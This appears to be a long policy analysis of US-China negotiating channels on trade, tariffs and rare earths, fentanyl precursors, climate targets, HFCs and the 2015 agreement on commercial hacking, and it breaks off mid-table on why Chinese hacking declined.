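Under Phase One, the two governments were to resolve disputes themselves, without a court or arbitrator. A government with a complaint would send a confidential "appeal" to an office in the other government, which had ten working days to assess it. Officials from the two sides then had until the twenty-first day to settle it, and their deputy ministers had until the forty-fifth. If they failed, the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier would meet within 30 days of a request.

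If they failed too, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure, such as a tariff. The other side could not retaliate if it thought the complaining side had acted in good faith. If it thought otherwise, its only remedy was to leave the agreement.

This mechanism was a serious attempt to solve the problem of promises with no due date, because it set a deadline for every complaint. It also let the complaining side decide the penalty. *Small Steps Toward the Next Phase of U.S.-China Trade Relations* calls the mechanism flawed.

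USTR set up its office for the procedure in February 2020, but the United States never announced a penalty under it. The Biden administration kept both the agreement and most of the tariffs. Because appeals are confidential, the two sides may have settled some small complaints privately. But the procedure was of little use against the large shortfall in purchases. It authorised tariffs, which the United States was already imposing, and a Chinese withdrawal would have ended the commitments that China was keeping.

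Washington eventually acted under American law instead. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (October 2025) announced an inquiry into China's compliance without mentioning the dispute procedure. Trump was about to meet Xi, and *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe of China's Compliance with Phase I Deal*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited a press report that he might drop the inquiry as part of a new deal. After Greer confirmed in February 2026 that the inquiry would continue, China threatened to retaliate against any resulting tariffs, according to Bloomberg's *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs*.

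### The working groups of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration brought back regular consultation on a smaller scale. In August 2023 the US Commerce Department and its Chinese counterpart agreed to form a commercial working group and to hold meetings where each side would explain how it enforced its export controls. The next month, the US Treasury set up an economic working group with China's finance ministry and a financial working group with China's central bank.

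The financial group was the most practical. Its members discussed money laundering and rehearsed what regulators would do if a large international bank failed. In August 2024 they exchanged lists of the officials to call in a financial emergency. The lists are useful, though no such emergency has tested them.

The economic group spent much of its time on American complaints that China was making far more electric cars, batteries and solar panels than its own consumers would buy. China denied that this was a problem. In May 2024, while the talks continued, the United States announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on Chinese electric vehicles and other goods. China's response was fairly mild, and the groups may have kept the dispute calmer, but they did not change either side's policy.

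### Tariffs against rare earths in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February he put a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods, blaming China for its part in the fentanyl trade, and in March he doubled it. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff of 34 percent. China matched it, and within days the new American tariffs had reached 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent.

China also had a stronger means of pressure than tariffs, which was its control over rare earths. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets for car motors, missiles and much else. On 4 April it began to require export licences for seven of them. Unlike a tariff, which makes goods more expensive, a missing licence can stop a production line, and by May some carmakers were pausing work for lack of magnets. China had used a similar measure in December 2024, when it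 banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips.

The two governments then met five times in under six months. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent, joined by Greer, led the American one.

In Geneva in May 2025, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for an initial 90 days and kept a new tariff of 10 percent, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The United States also kept its 20 percent fentanyl tariff. China promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April.

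This truce began to fail within weeks. Washington thought China had promised to allow rare earth exports, but China kept its licensing system and approved exports slowly. China objected to new American guidance that companies anywhere risked breaking US law by using certain Huawei AI chips. In late May the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Trump accused China of violating the agreement.

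In London in June, negotiators repaired the truce. China agreed to approve rare-earth licences faster, and in exchange the United States agreed to lift the restrictions it had imposed in late May. US officials had long insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to bargaining, and the deal made that position harder to maintain.

At talks in Stockholm in July, the two sides made no major new concessions but prepared an extension of the tariff truce. Trump signed the extension on 11 August, just before the 90-day truce expired, moving the deadline to 10 November.

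In Madrid in September, US and Chinese negotiators agreed on the outline of a deal to put the American business of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under mostly American ownership, as US law required.

Two weeks later the truce broke again. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, which immediately added thousands of firms. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to license goods made in other countries if they contained even traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

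The negotiators settled the terms in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in October, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its new blacklist rule. The United States also halved the fentanyl tariff, and both sides suspended fees on each other's ships. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028.

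Most of this deal only reversed measures the two governments had taken against each other in the previous months. Even the soybean promise was roughly a return to normal, since China had bought about 27 million tonnes in 2024, before it stopped buying during the dispute. Bloomberg judged in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China's export controls had helped make Washington back down. That seems right, because Washington gave up a security measure it had announced only a month earlier.

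China made only a limited concession. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, stressed in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had paused restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its licensing system. China still bans exports of these minerals for American military use.

The talks helped because the same few negotiators were on call, so each breakdown led to a meeting within weeks. But the meetings could not prevent the breakdowns, which came from new restrictions that one government or the other kept issuing between rounds.

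### Fentanyl and linkage

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. Chinese companies make many of the chemicals, called precursors, that Mexican gangs use to produce it. The United States wants China to stop this trade. China has few fentanyl users and has tended to treat its help as a favour it can withdraw.

In 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control fentanyl and all its chemical relatives as a class. China did so in May 2019, and direct shipments of the finished drug to the United States fell sharply. Traffickers then bought precursors from China and made the drug in Mexico. So China kept a significant promise and its exporters changed their behaviour, but Americans could still get fentanyl.

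China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 it agreed to resume cooperation, and in return the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. The two governments set up a counternarcotics working group, which first met in Beijing in January 2024. That September, China imposed controls on three fentanyl precursors. The United Nations had added them to its list of controlled chemicals in 2022, so China was late in meeting an international obligation.

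In 2025 Trump reversed the linkage by punishing China for doing too little about fentanyl. His fentanyl tariff reached 20 percent, and China called it blackmail. Under the Busan deal he cut the tariff to 10 percent on 10 November, and on the same day China began requiring licences to export 13 precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not let him impose tariffs, which ended the fentanyl tariff and the others he had based on that law. China kept cooperating even though the tariff was gone. In August, acting on American information, it arrested 21 of its citizens for making and distributing precursors. By Xi's visit in September it had also placed controls on the orphines, another family of synthetic opioids, and restricted exports of two more precursors, according to White House highlights published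 by Tulsa Today (2026).

This might mean China didn't need the tariff as a reason to act. But the ruling left Trump free to raise tariffs under other laws, and China had a summit to prepare, so it was still under pressure. The United States was also still asking China to make its controls on precursors permanent.

Fentanyl now kills fewer people in the United States, but it is hard to give the talks or the tariff much credit. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. The decline began around mid-2023, while China was still refusing to cooperate, and most of it came before the first fentanyl tariff.

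Some evidence suggests that supply did shrink. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from almost 20 percent in 2023 to about 11 percent in 2024. Peter Reuter of the University of Maryland and colleagues argued in Science in January 2026 that the trade had suffered a supply shock, based partly on a fall in deaths in Canada at about the same time. They thought that Chinese action against precursors might be one cause but could not show it. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, more treatment and fighting among Mexican gangs could also have helped reduce deaths. Later Chinese controls may have kept supply down, but arrest counts and lists of banned chemicals can't show that, especially when chemists can switch to precursors that are not yet banned.

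### The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment

By 2026 the US administration had lowered its aims. When an interviewer asked Greer in May whether it was giving up on reforming China's economy, he answered, "I would say, mostly." He wanted "managed trade" instead, in which the two governments agree on what to buy and sell, with perhaps some reform "around the edges".

The two boards resulted from this approach. Trump and Xi chartered them in Beijing in May 2026 and put them into operation in September. The Board of Trade deals with goods that neither side considers sensitive. Greer has said it does not cover national security export controls, according to STL.News' *US, China Strike $30 Billion Trade Framework as Deficit Falls* (2026). The Board of Investment has the looser task of discussing investment opportunities and obstacles.

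In September the Board of Trade produced a plan for each country to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The American list has 77 items, such as toys, curtains and electric shavers. Ziady reported in *US and China agree to cut tariffs on $60 billion* that the Chinese list has 1,619, including corn, wheat, frozen meat and medical devices. Tariffs on about 90 percent of the products on each list would return to the ordinary rates that WTO members pay. Soybeans are not on the Chinese list, which disappointed American farmers.

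None of these cuts had taken effect by late November. The two governments first had to finish their domestic legal procedures and then lower the tariffs simultaneously. Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods* reported that they had announced neither exact rates nor a date. The board held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November. Its farm working group met for two days in Beijing later that month and discussed regulation and market access, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. The trade commission's groups did much the same work before 2017.

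China has also promised new purchases, including at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. Its record on the Busan promises is mixed so far. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 6 November, he and Greer warned China about possible shortfalls (Moroses, *Bessent, Greer Warn China Over Trade Truce Commitments*, 2026). The soybean promise is probably the easiest of these to keep, because Chinese state companies buy soybeans in bulk and China needs to import them from someone.

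The truce has held, but its extensions have become shorter. In September, Bessent and He extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, while they explored a bigger deal. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, even though it had just accused Washington of breaking the leaders' understandings through new rules on AI chips.

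The next day the Trump administration proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, arguing that China's subsidised factories produce too much. The tariff would mostly replace those the Supreme Court had struck down and would raise current rates by about 7.5 percentage points. Reuters, in The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*, reported that this stays within the limit the leaders had agreed. But under the proposal Washington could raise the rate to as much as 40 percent if it finds that China is not engaging adequately, according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026).

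Public hearings on the tariff begin on 25 January, two weeks after the truce runs out, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Before then, Trump and Xi may meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had told Fox News Xi would come. A day earlier, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 had quoted him more vaguely as saying that China would be represented in some way.

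## Climate talks and the joint announcements of 2014 to 2023

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gases than any other countries, and for almost twenty years they opposed each other in the UN climate negotiations. The 1992 UN climate convention split countries roughly into developed and developing. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for developed countries, so China had none. The United States never joined the protocol. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, China resisted any international review of its emissions reports. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, recalled in Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019) that China gave way only after Barack Obama walked unannounced into a meeting between the Chinese premier and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa.

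Five years later, the American and Chinese presidents stood together in Beijing and announced their emission targets.

### The working group of 2013

Stern's counterpart was Xie Zhenhua, vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency. By Stern's estimate, they met more than a hundred times. When John Kerry became secretary of state in 2013, he wanted to do more with China on climate, and on 13 April the two governments set up the Climate Change Working Group, led by Stern and Xie. It was to meet at least twice a year and report to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, whose annual meeting gave it a deadline.

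The group began with practical projects, and its first report lists five subjects (U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group, 2013): trucks and other vehicles, electricity grids, capturing carbon from coal plants, energy efficiency, and emissions data. It added forests and industrial boilers a year later. Agencies with similar jobs worked together. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and China's environment ministry planned to test the same truck engine in both countries and compare the results. American officials also helped the planning agency develop emissions reporting for ten sectors, including power, steel and cement.

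The group had promised detailed plans for all five projects by October 2013, but the governments did not agree on them until February 2014. In its second report, the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) expected China to finish strict new exhaust standards by about the end of 2017. China published the standard for cars a year early and the one for trucks about six months late. Severe smog in its cities gave it good reason to adopt such standards even without the talks.

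### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents use Obama's visit to Beijing that November to jointly announce their targets for the 2015 Paris climate conference. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree, because it usually sided with other developing countries. He proposed it to Xie in February, and Kerry raised it with Xi Jinping.

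The talks were partly public. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), published that month, the two governments said they would use the working group to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. Officials therefore had an ordinary reason to keep meeting, and the plan for a joint announcement never leaked.

They still needed their presidents to push the deal through. Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* reconstructs the talks with the help of Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. Obama wrote to Xi in March. In June the EPA proposed cutting carbon emissions from American power plants by 30 percent by 2030, which helped convince the Chinese that Washington was serious. In July Chinese officials said that a deal might have to wait until 2015. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month a Chinese vice premier told him in New York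 that Xi had decided to go ahead. China gave its figures only in late October, about two weeks before the announcement.

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), dated 12 November, contains these targets:

- The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level in 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28 percent.
- China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to make best efforts to peak early. It also intended to get around 20 percent of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

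Neither target was legally binding. China's target covered only carbon dioxide and set no limit on how high emissions could be at their peak, so they could rise by any amount before it.

### How much of this was new

China's leaders had already decided most of what they announced. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but Podesta said the Chinese told them that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030. The 20 percent figure was also an existing internal goal. The White House predicted in its fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, that China would peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms and its plans to reduce air pollution. Those plans were well under way, as China had banned most new coal power plants around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in September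 2013.

American negotiators made real but small gains by persuading China to publish the 20 percent goal, add the words about peaking early, and announce its target in 2014.

China's later pledges also suggest that it didn't need the talks to set targets. In September 2020 Xi promised that China would become carbon neutral before 2060, and in December he raised the non-fossil goal for 2030 to around 25 percent. Both pledges went well beyond those of 2014, and Xi made them more than three years after Donald Trump ended the climate talks. However, European leaders had been pressing Xi, and he may have expected a new US president.

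The American target was also based on domestic policy. Congress would not pass a climate law, so officials calculated what they could achieve under existing ones. Trump later scrapped the power plant rule. Stern said in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* that the power sector met the rule's goals anyway, because the economy was already moving that way. But in 2024 total US emissions were only about 20 percent below their 2005 level, and they rose in 2025, so the United States missed the target it had announced in Beijing.

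### The effect on the Paris Agreement

The announcement probably mattered more to other countries. Governments had already agreed in 2013 that each would propose its own contribution, and the European Union had settled its target in October 2014. But many developing countries had joined China in arguing that rich countries should act first, and now China had named a date for its own emissions to peak. Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian environment minister, told Goodell that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics".

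By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 countries had submitted targets. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern called the joint announcement the most important single event in bringing about the agreement. He is not a neutral source, because he negotiated it, and many of those countries would have submitted some target anyway.

The wording of the Paris Agreement is better evidence. Since 1992, developing countries had relied on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" to argue that they should do less. In Beijing, Obama and Xi added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which meant that a country's obligations could change as it grew richer, instead of depending on which list it had been on in 1992. Negotiators used the same phrase in Lima a month later, and it is now in the Paris Agreement. CSIS's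 *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement* credited the Beijing text with overcoming the disagreement in Lima.

The same thing happened with the review of countries' reports, the issue that had nearly wrecked the Copenhagen talks. In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the two presidents backed a stronger system of reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it "in light of their capacities". The Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined, has almost the same words, so the US-China channel clearly shaped it.

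That treaty is only partly binding. Sue Biniaz, the lead US climate lawyer at the time, explained in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026) that countries must submit a target, update it and undergo review, but they choose the target themselves and have no legal duty to meet it. She doubts that the United States or China would have joined an agreement with binding, negotiated targets.

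The two governments also helped bring the agreement into force early. It needed at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, and the United States and China accounted for about 38 percent. Both joined on 3 September 2016, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016). The agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Trump won the US election. Its rules barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump's first withdrawal therefore took effect only in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within four months.

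### HFC gases: a binding agreement

Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) because these gases do not destroy the ozone layer, but they warm the climate far more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed cutting HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. China and India objected that HFCs belonged in the climate talks, where developing countries had no binding obligations.

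Stern and Xie negotiated a short text on HFCs in Beijing and then by phone. Obama and Xi approved it on 8 June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed for the first time to use the Protocol to reduce HFCs. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. In September the presidents backed a formal group to discuss an amendment, including its costs and who would pay them.

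Other countries held out, and the group did not form until November 2015. In September 2016 Obama and Xi committed to reaching an amendment that year, with an early date for developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs. Almost 200 countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, that October. Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019. China had to freeze its production and use in 2024 and must cut them by 80 percent by 2045.

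These limits are legally binding, unlike the Paris targets. The negotiators could add them to a treaty that already had annual reporting, restrictions on trade with countries outside it and a fund to help developing countries pay. Developing countries had accepted obligations under the Protocol before, usually with about ten extra years to meet them. HFCs also come from a fairly small industry, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects a whole economy. American chemical companies sold substitutes and supported the amendment, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

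China's change of position in 2013 is some of the best evidence that these talks altered its behaviour, because it accepted a route it had opposed. But China also had financial reasons to change. In April 2013 the Protocol's fund had agreed to pay it up to $385 million to phase out an older group of gases. In May the European Union stopped accepting the lucrative carbon credits that Chinese factories earned by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. The Protocol had become a more attractive source of money than the climate talks, and the meeting at Sunnylands gave Xi an occasion to change position.

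### From Glasgow to Sunnylands, 2021 to 2024

Biden made Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought Xie back as his counterpart. They restarted the talks in Shanghai in April 2021. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, the two countries issued a joint declaration. China promised a national plan on methane, and both sides agreed to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s. China did not join the Global Methane Pledge, a promise led by the United States and the European Union to cut the world's methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030.

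Stern had hoped since 2009 that climate could be a "positive pillar" in a difficult relationship. By 2021 China was less willing to keep climate separate from other issues. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that September that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended the climate talks and cooperation on drugs, before the new group had started regular work.

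The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2022. Kerry and Xie spent four days at Sunnylands in November 2023. In the resulting statement, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, both countries recommitted to the Glasgow declaration, put the working group into operation, and backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. Countries at the UN conference in Dubai adopted that goal a month later, but the G20 had already endorsed it in September.

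In the statement, both countries also promised that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. WRI's *US and China Resume Climate Cooperation Ahead of Biden-Xi Meeting* called this the most striking part of the statement, because China's earlier target had left out methane.

The statement did not limit new coal plants. China had more than 130 gigawatts of coal power under construction at the time, according to the University of Maryland. In 2024 it started building about 95 gigawatts more, the most in almost a decade. Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, who had replaced Kerry and Xie, led the working group when it met in Washington in May 2024 and in Beijing that September. They discussed methane, the energy transition and the coming 2035 targets.

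### What outsiders could check

Carbon dioxide is the easiest of these gases to check. Most of it comes from burning fuel, which can be traced through customs records, power output and company accounts. Satellite images also show new coal plants and solar farms. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, estimates China's emissions every quarter from official and commercial data. But errors in the data can make such estimates wrong. In 2015 China revised its energy statistics and revealed that it had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than it had reported.

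Scientists can compare a government's reports on industrial gases with measurements of the air. In September 2015 China promised to effectively control its HFC-23 emissions by 2020, and it later reported large cuts. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that global emissions of the gas had reached a record high in 2018, although the cuts reported by China and India should have brought them down sharply. Later measurements from a South Korean island pointed to eastern China as a major source.

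Methane emissions are harder to check because the gas leaks from coal mines, pipelines, rice fields, livestock and landfills, and nobody pays for what escapes. Satellites can find large plumes but miss many small sources. China published its methane plan a week before the Sunnylands statement. The plan set no overall target for reducing emissions, so even perfect measurements could not be checked against one. Stern said in November 2024 that he did not think China had done enough about methane.

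### After January 2025

Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement again on his first day back in office, and official climate cooperation with China stopped. In January 2026 the White House announced that the country would also leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved with almost no opposition. Biniaz pointed out that US officials had kept working on climate in Trump's first term, and some had argued for staying in the Paris Agreement. She thinks a future president could rejoin both treaties without another Senate vote, but no court has tested that argument. Trump did not include the Montreal Protocol among the treaties and organisations he decided to leave in January.

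China kept its promise to cover all greenhouse gases in its next target, even though the American officials who had negotiated with it had left office. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035 and try to do better. This is China's first target for an absolute cut, but it is weak, since analysts had calculated that a cut of about 30 percent would fit the Paris temperature goals. China also did not give the year or level of the peak, so the target does not set a definite amount of emissions. In December 2024 the United States had announced a much larger target, a cut of 61 to 66 percent below 2005 levels by 2035, but Trump abandoned it a month later.

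Stern expected American states, cities, scholars and former officials to maintain some contact with China. California, for example, had signed climate agreements with several Chinese provinces and cities.

China's carbon dioxide emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, according to *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*, a dpa-AFX report on Myllyvirta's work. They fell by 1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Myllyvirta, *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, 2026) and by 3.1 percent in the third (Myllyvirta, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, 2026). Part of this is temporary, because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has cut oil supplies. Myllyvirta told AFP that oil use would rebound somewhat if prices came down, though it had very likely peaked before the crisis (Arab News, *China sees fastest emissions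 drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war*, 2026). Coal use is falling too, as China adds wind and solar power and its construction industry shrinks. China's emissions may therefore have peaked about six years before the date it announced with Obama, for reasons that have little to do with talks with the United States.

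## The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

John Kerry announced a working group on cybersecurity on 13 April 2013, the same day the two governments set up their climate group. Washington's main complaint was that hackers employed by the Chinese state were breaking into American companies and passing what they stole to Chinese competitors. Two months earlier Mandiant, an American security company, had traced break-ins at 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, a claim China denied.

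### The working group and the indictments

The group first met in Washington on 8 July 2013, with military and civilian officials on both sides. The United States agreed to China's demand to discuss economic theft separately from military hacking and espionage, according to the National University of Singapore (2017).

American officials believed that every government spies to protect its security, but that no government should steal trade secrets to help its own companies. They wanted China to accept this distinction. The Diplomat (2015) explained that Washington used its own police and security agencies to counter Chinese security espionage, but would not normally ask China through diplomats to stop it.

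China did not accept the distinction, though its denials may have been softening. James Lewis, a former US official, told Congress that the Chinese privately "aren't disavowing it anymore", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). But Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had just leaked documents about American hacking, including operations against Chinese networks. China could now reply that the United States was the worse offender.

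On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on charges of stealing secrets from nuclear power, metals and solar companies to benefit Chinese state-owned firms (DW, *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges*, 2014). The United States had never before charged foreign officials with commercial hacking, and it had little hope of arresting them. China called the charges fabricated and suspended the working group, citing a US "lack of sincerity" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014). The group never resumed. The June 2015 Strategic and Economic Dialogue listed 127 outcomes, but a cyber agreement was not among them (Segal, *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, 2015).

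### The sanctions threat

In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that let him impose sanctions on foreign hackers and those who benefited from their work. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi Jinping was due in the United States three weeks later for his first state visit.

According to *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016), the leak was meant to force China to act before the visit. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at about that time and apparently warned that hacking could spoil the summit. Xi agreed to send a special envoy.

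Xi Jinping chose Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who oversaw the police, the courts and the civilian intelligence service. China Daily (2015) reported that Meng spent four days in Washington with officials from the ministries of public security, state security, justice and information technology. Including several ministries helped with a long-standing problem, since a single Chinese ministry could rarely commit the others. After an all-night meeting, an American official spoke of "substantial agreement". Fortune (2015) reported that the two sides had not settled the issue of sanctions but did not want it to overshadow Xi's visit.

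Obama kept up the pressure on 16 September, calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The full wording, which the White House published, limited the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

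The promise therefore did not restrict most espionage. Either government could still hack the other's ministries, or steal a weapon design from a private company for its own armed forces. Nor would the agreement have prohibited the theft of personnel files on millions of US government employees, which American officials had blamed on China in June 2015. A government could also deny that it "knowingly" supported a hacker, or that the purpose was commercial. The text included no penalties or inspections.

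Glaser and Vitello add that the two sides promised not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in peacetime. In the weaker White House text, the two sides only welcome a UN expert report that included a voluntary rule against damaging such infrastructure.

China made the main concession. Xi accepted a distinction his government had resisted for years, while the United States gave up little because it had always maintained that it did not steal for its companies. Some Chinese analysts criticised him for it, though only in private, according to Glaser and Vitello. In November the G20 leaders, including China's, endorsed a similar rule.

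### The dialogue and the hotline

The presidents also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that would meet twice a year. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led it for the United States, and Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, for China.

The dialogue centered on requests for help. If the FBI traced an attack to a server in Shanghai, for example, it could ask the Chinese police for evidence or help stopping the attack. The ministers would review how quickly and how well each side had responded. Officials also had a hotline, mainly for raising problems with a request to a higher level rather than for warning of a cyberattack in progress.

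According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the American co-chairs described the dialogue as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. But the procedure suited ordinary crime much better than state espionage, because China would have had to investigate its own spies. The Chinese army did not take part, even though the indicted officers belonged to it (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2015).

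Outsiders had no way to check China's account of who stole the personnel files. China arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's visit and said they were connected to the theft. After the first ministerial meeting, in December 2015, the state news agency Xinhua reported that the case was a crime and not a state attack.

The dialogue still produced some useful results. Officials agreed on what a request should contain, held a joint exercise in April 2016 and planned to share samples of malicious software. The hotline took longer to set up. In June 2016 the two sides settled its scope and procedures and planned a test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). They welcomed its launch that December, more than a year after the presidents had promised it. The published summaries don't mention any case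 in which it was used.

By 2016 the ministers were recommending one meeting a year instead of two, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Under Donald Trump, the law enforcement track of the Comprehensive Dialogue took over discussion of cybercrime. At the track's only meeting, in October 2017, both sides reaffirmed the 2015 promise and agreed to keep the hotline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017).

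### Counting the break-ins

The early evidence on compliance was contradictory. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement. In November the US counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" of a change, but other American officials told the Washington Post anonymously that the Chinese army had cut back its commercial theft.

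The most detailed study is *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. It covers 72 hacking groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye counted a "compromise" each time one of these groups entered a victim's network from outside. The data came from its investigations of hacked organisations, the customer networks it monitored and its security products. FireEye found 262 compromises from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

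The number of compromises active each month began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It fell 90 percent over two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). It fell fastest in the summer of 2015, just before the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. In 2016 the groups carried out no more than ten attacks a month, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016).

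This is good evidence that something changed, especially since security companies usually have more to gain from alarming their customers. But FireEye counted break-ins at both public and private organisations, so its total includes espionage that the agreement allowed and is not a direct measure of compliance. The counts for the last months were also probably too low, because victims often take months to notice an intruder. Mandiant reported a median of 146 days for 2015.

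Thirteen of the groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Their targets included semiconductor firms and an American healthcare organisation. At one American technology company, hackers gathered files on navigation software, apparently to copy them out of its network. FireEye pointed out that such software has both military and commercial uses, which makes it hard to tell whether a theft would break the promise.

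### Why the hacking fell

Four explanations are common, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions | A sharp fall from August 2015, and a return when the threat faded | The steepest fall came that summer, but the decline was already a year old |
| Exposure and indictments | A fall from mid-2014, mainly among army hackers | The decline began at about the time of the indictments |
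| Reorganisation of the army | Less hacking by army units, then more disciplined work under new management | The army centralised its hackers at the end of 2015, and the civilian intelligence service took over much commercial theft |
| Better concealment | A fall in detected break-ins but not in theft, with old cases surfacing later | Investigators later found large operations that had continued throughout |

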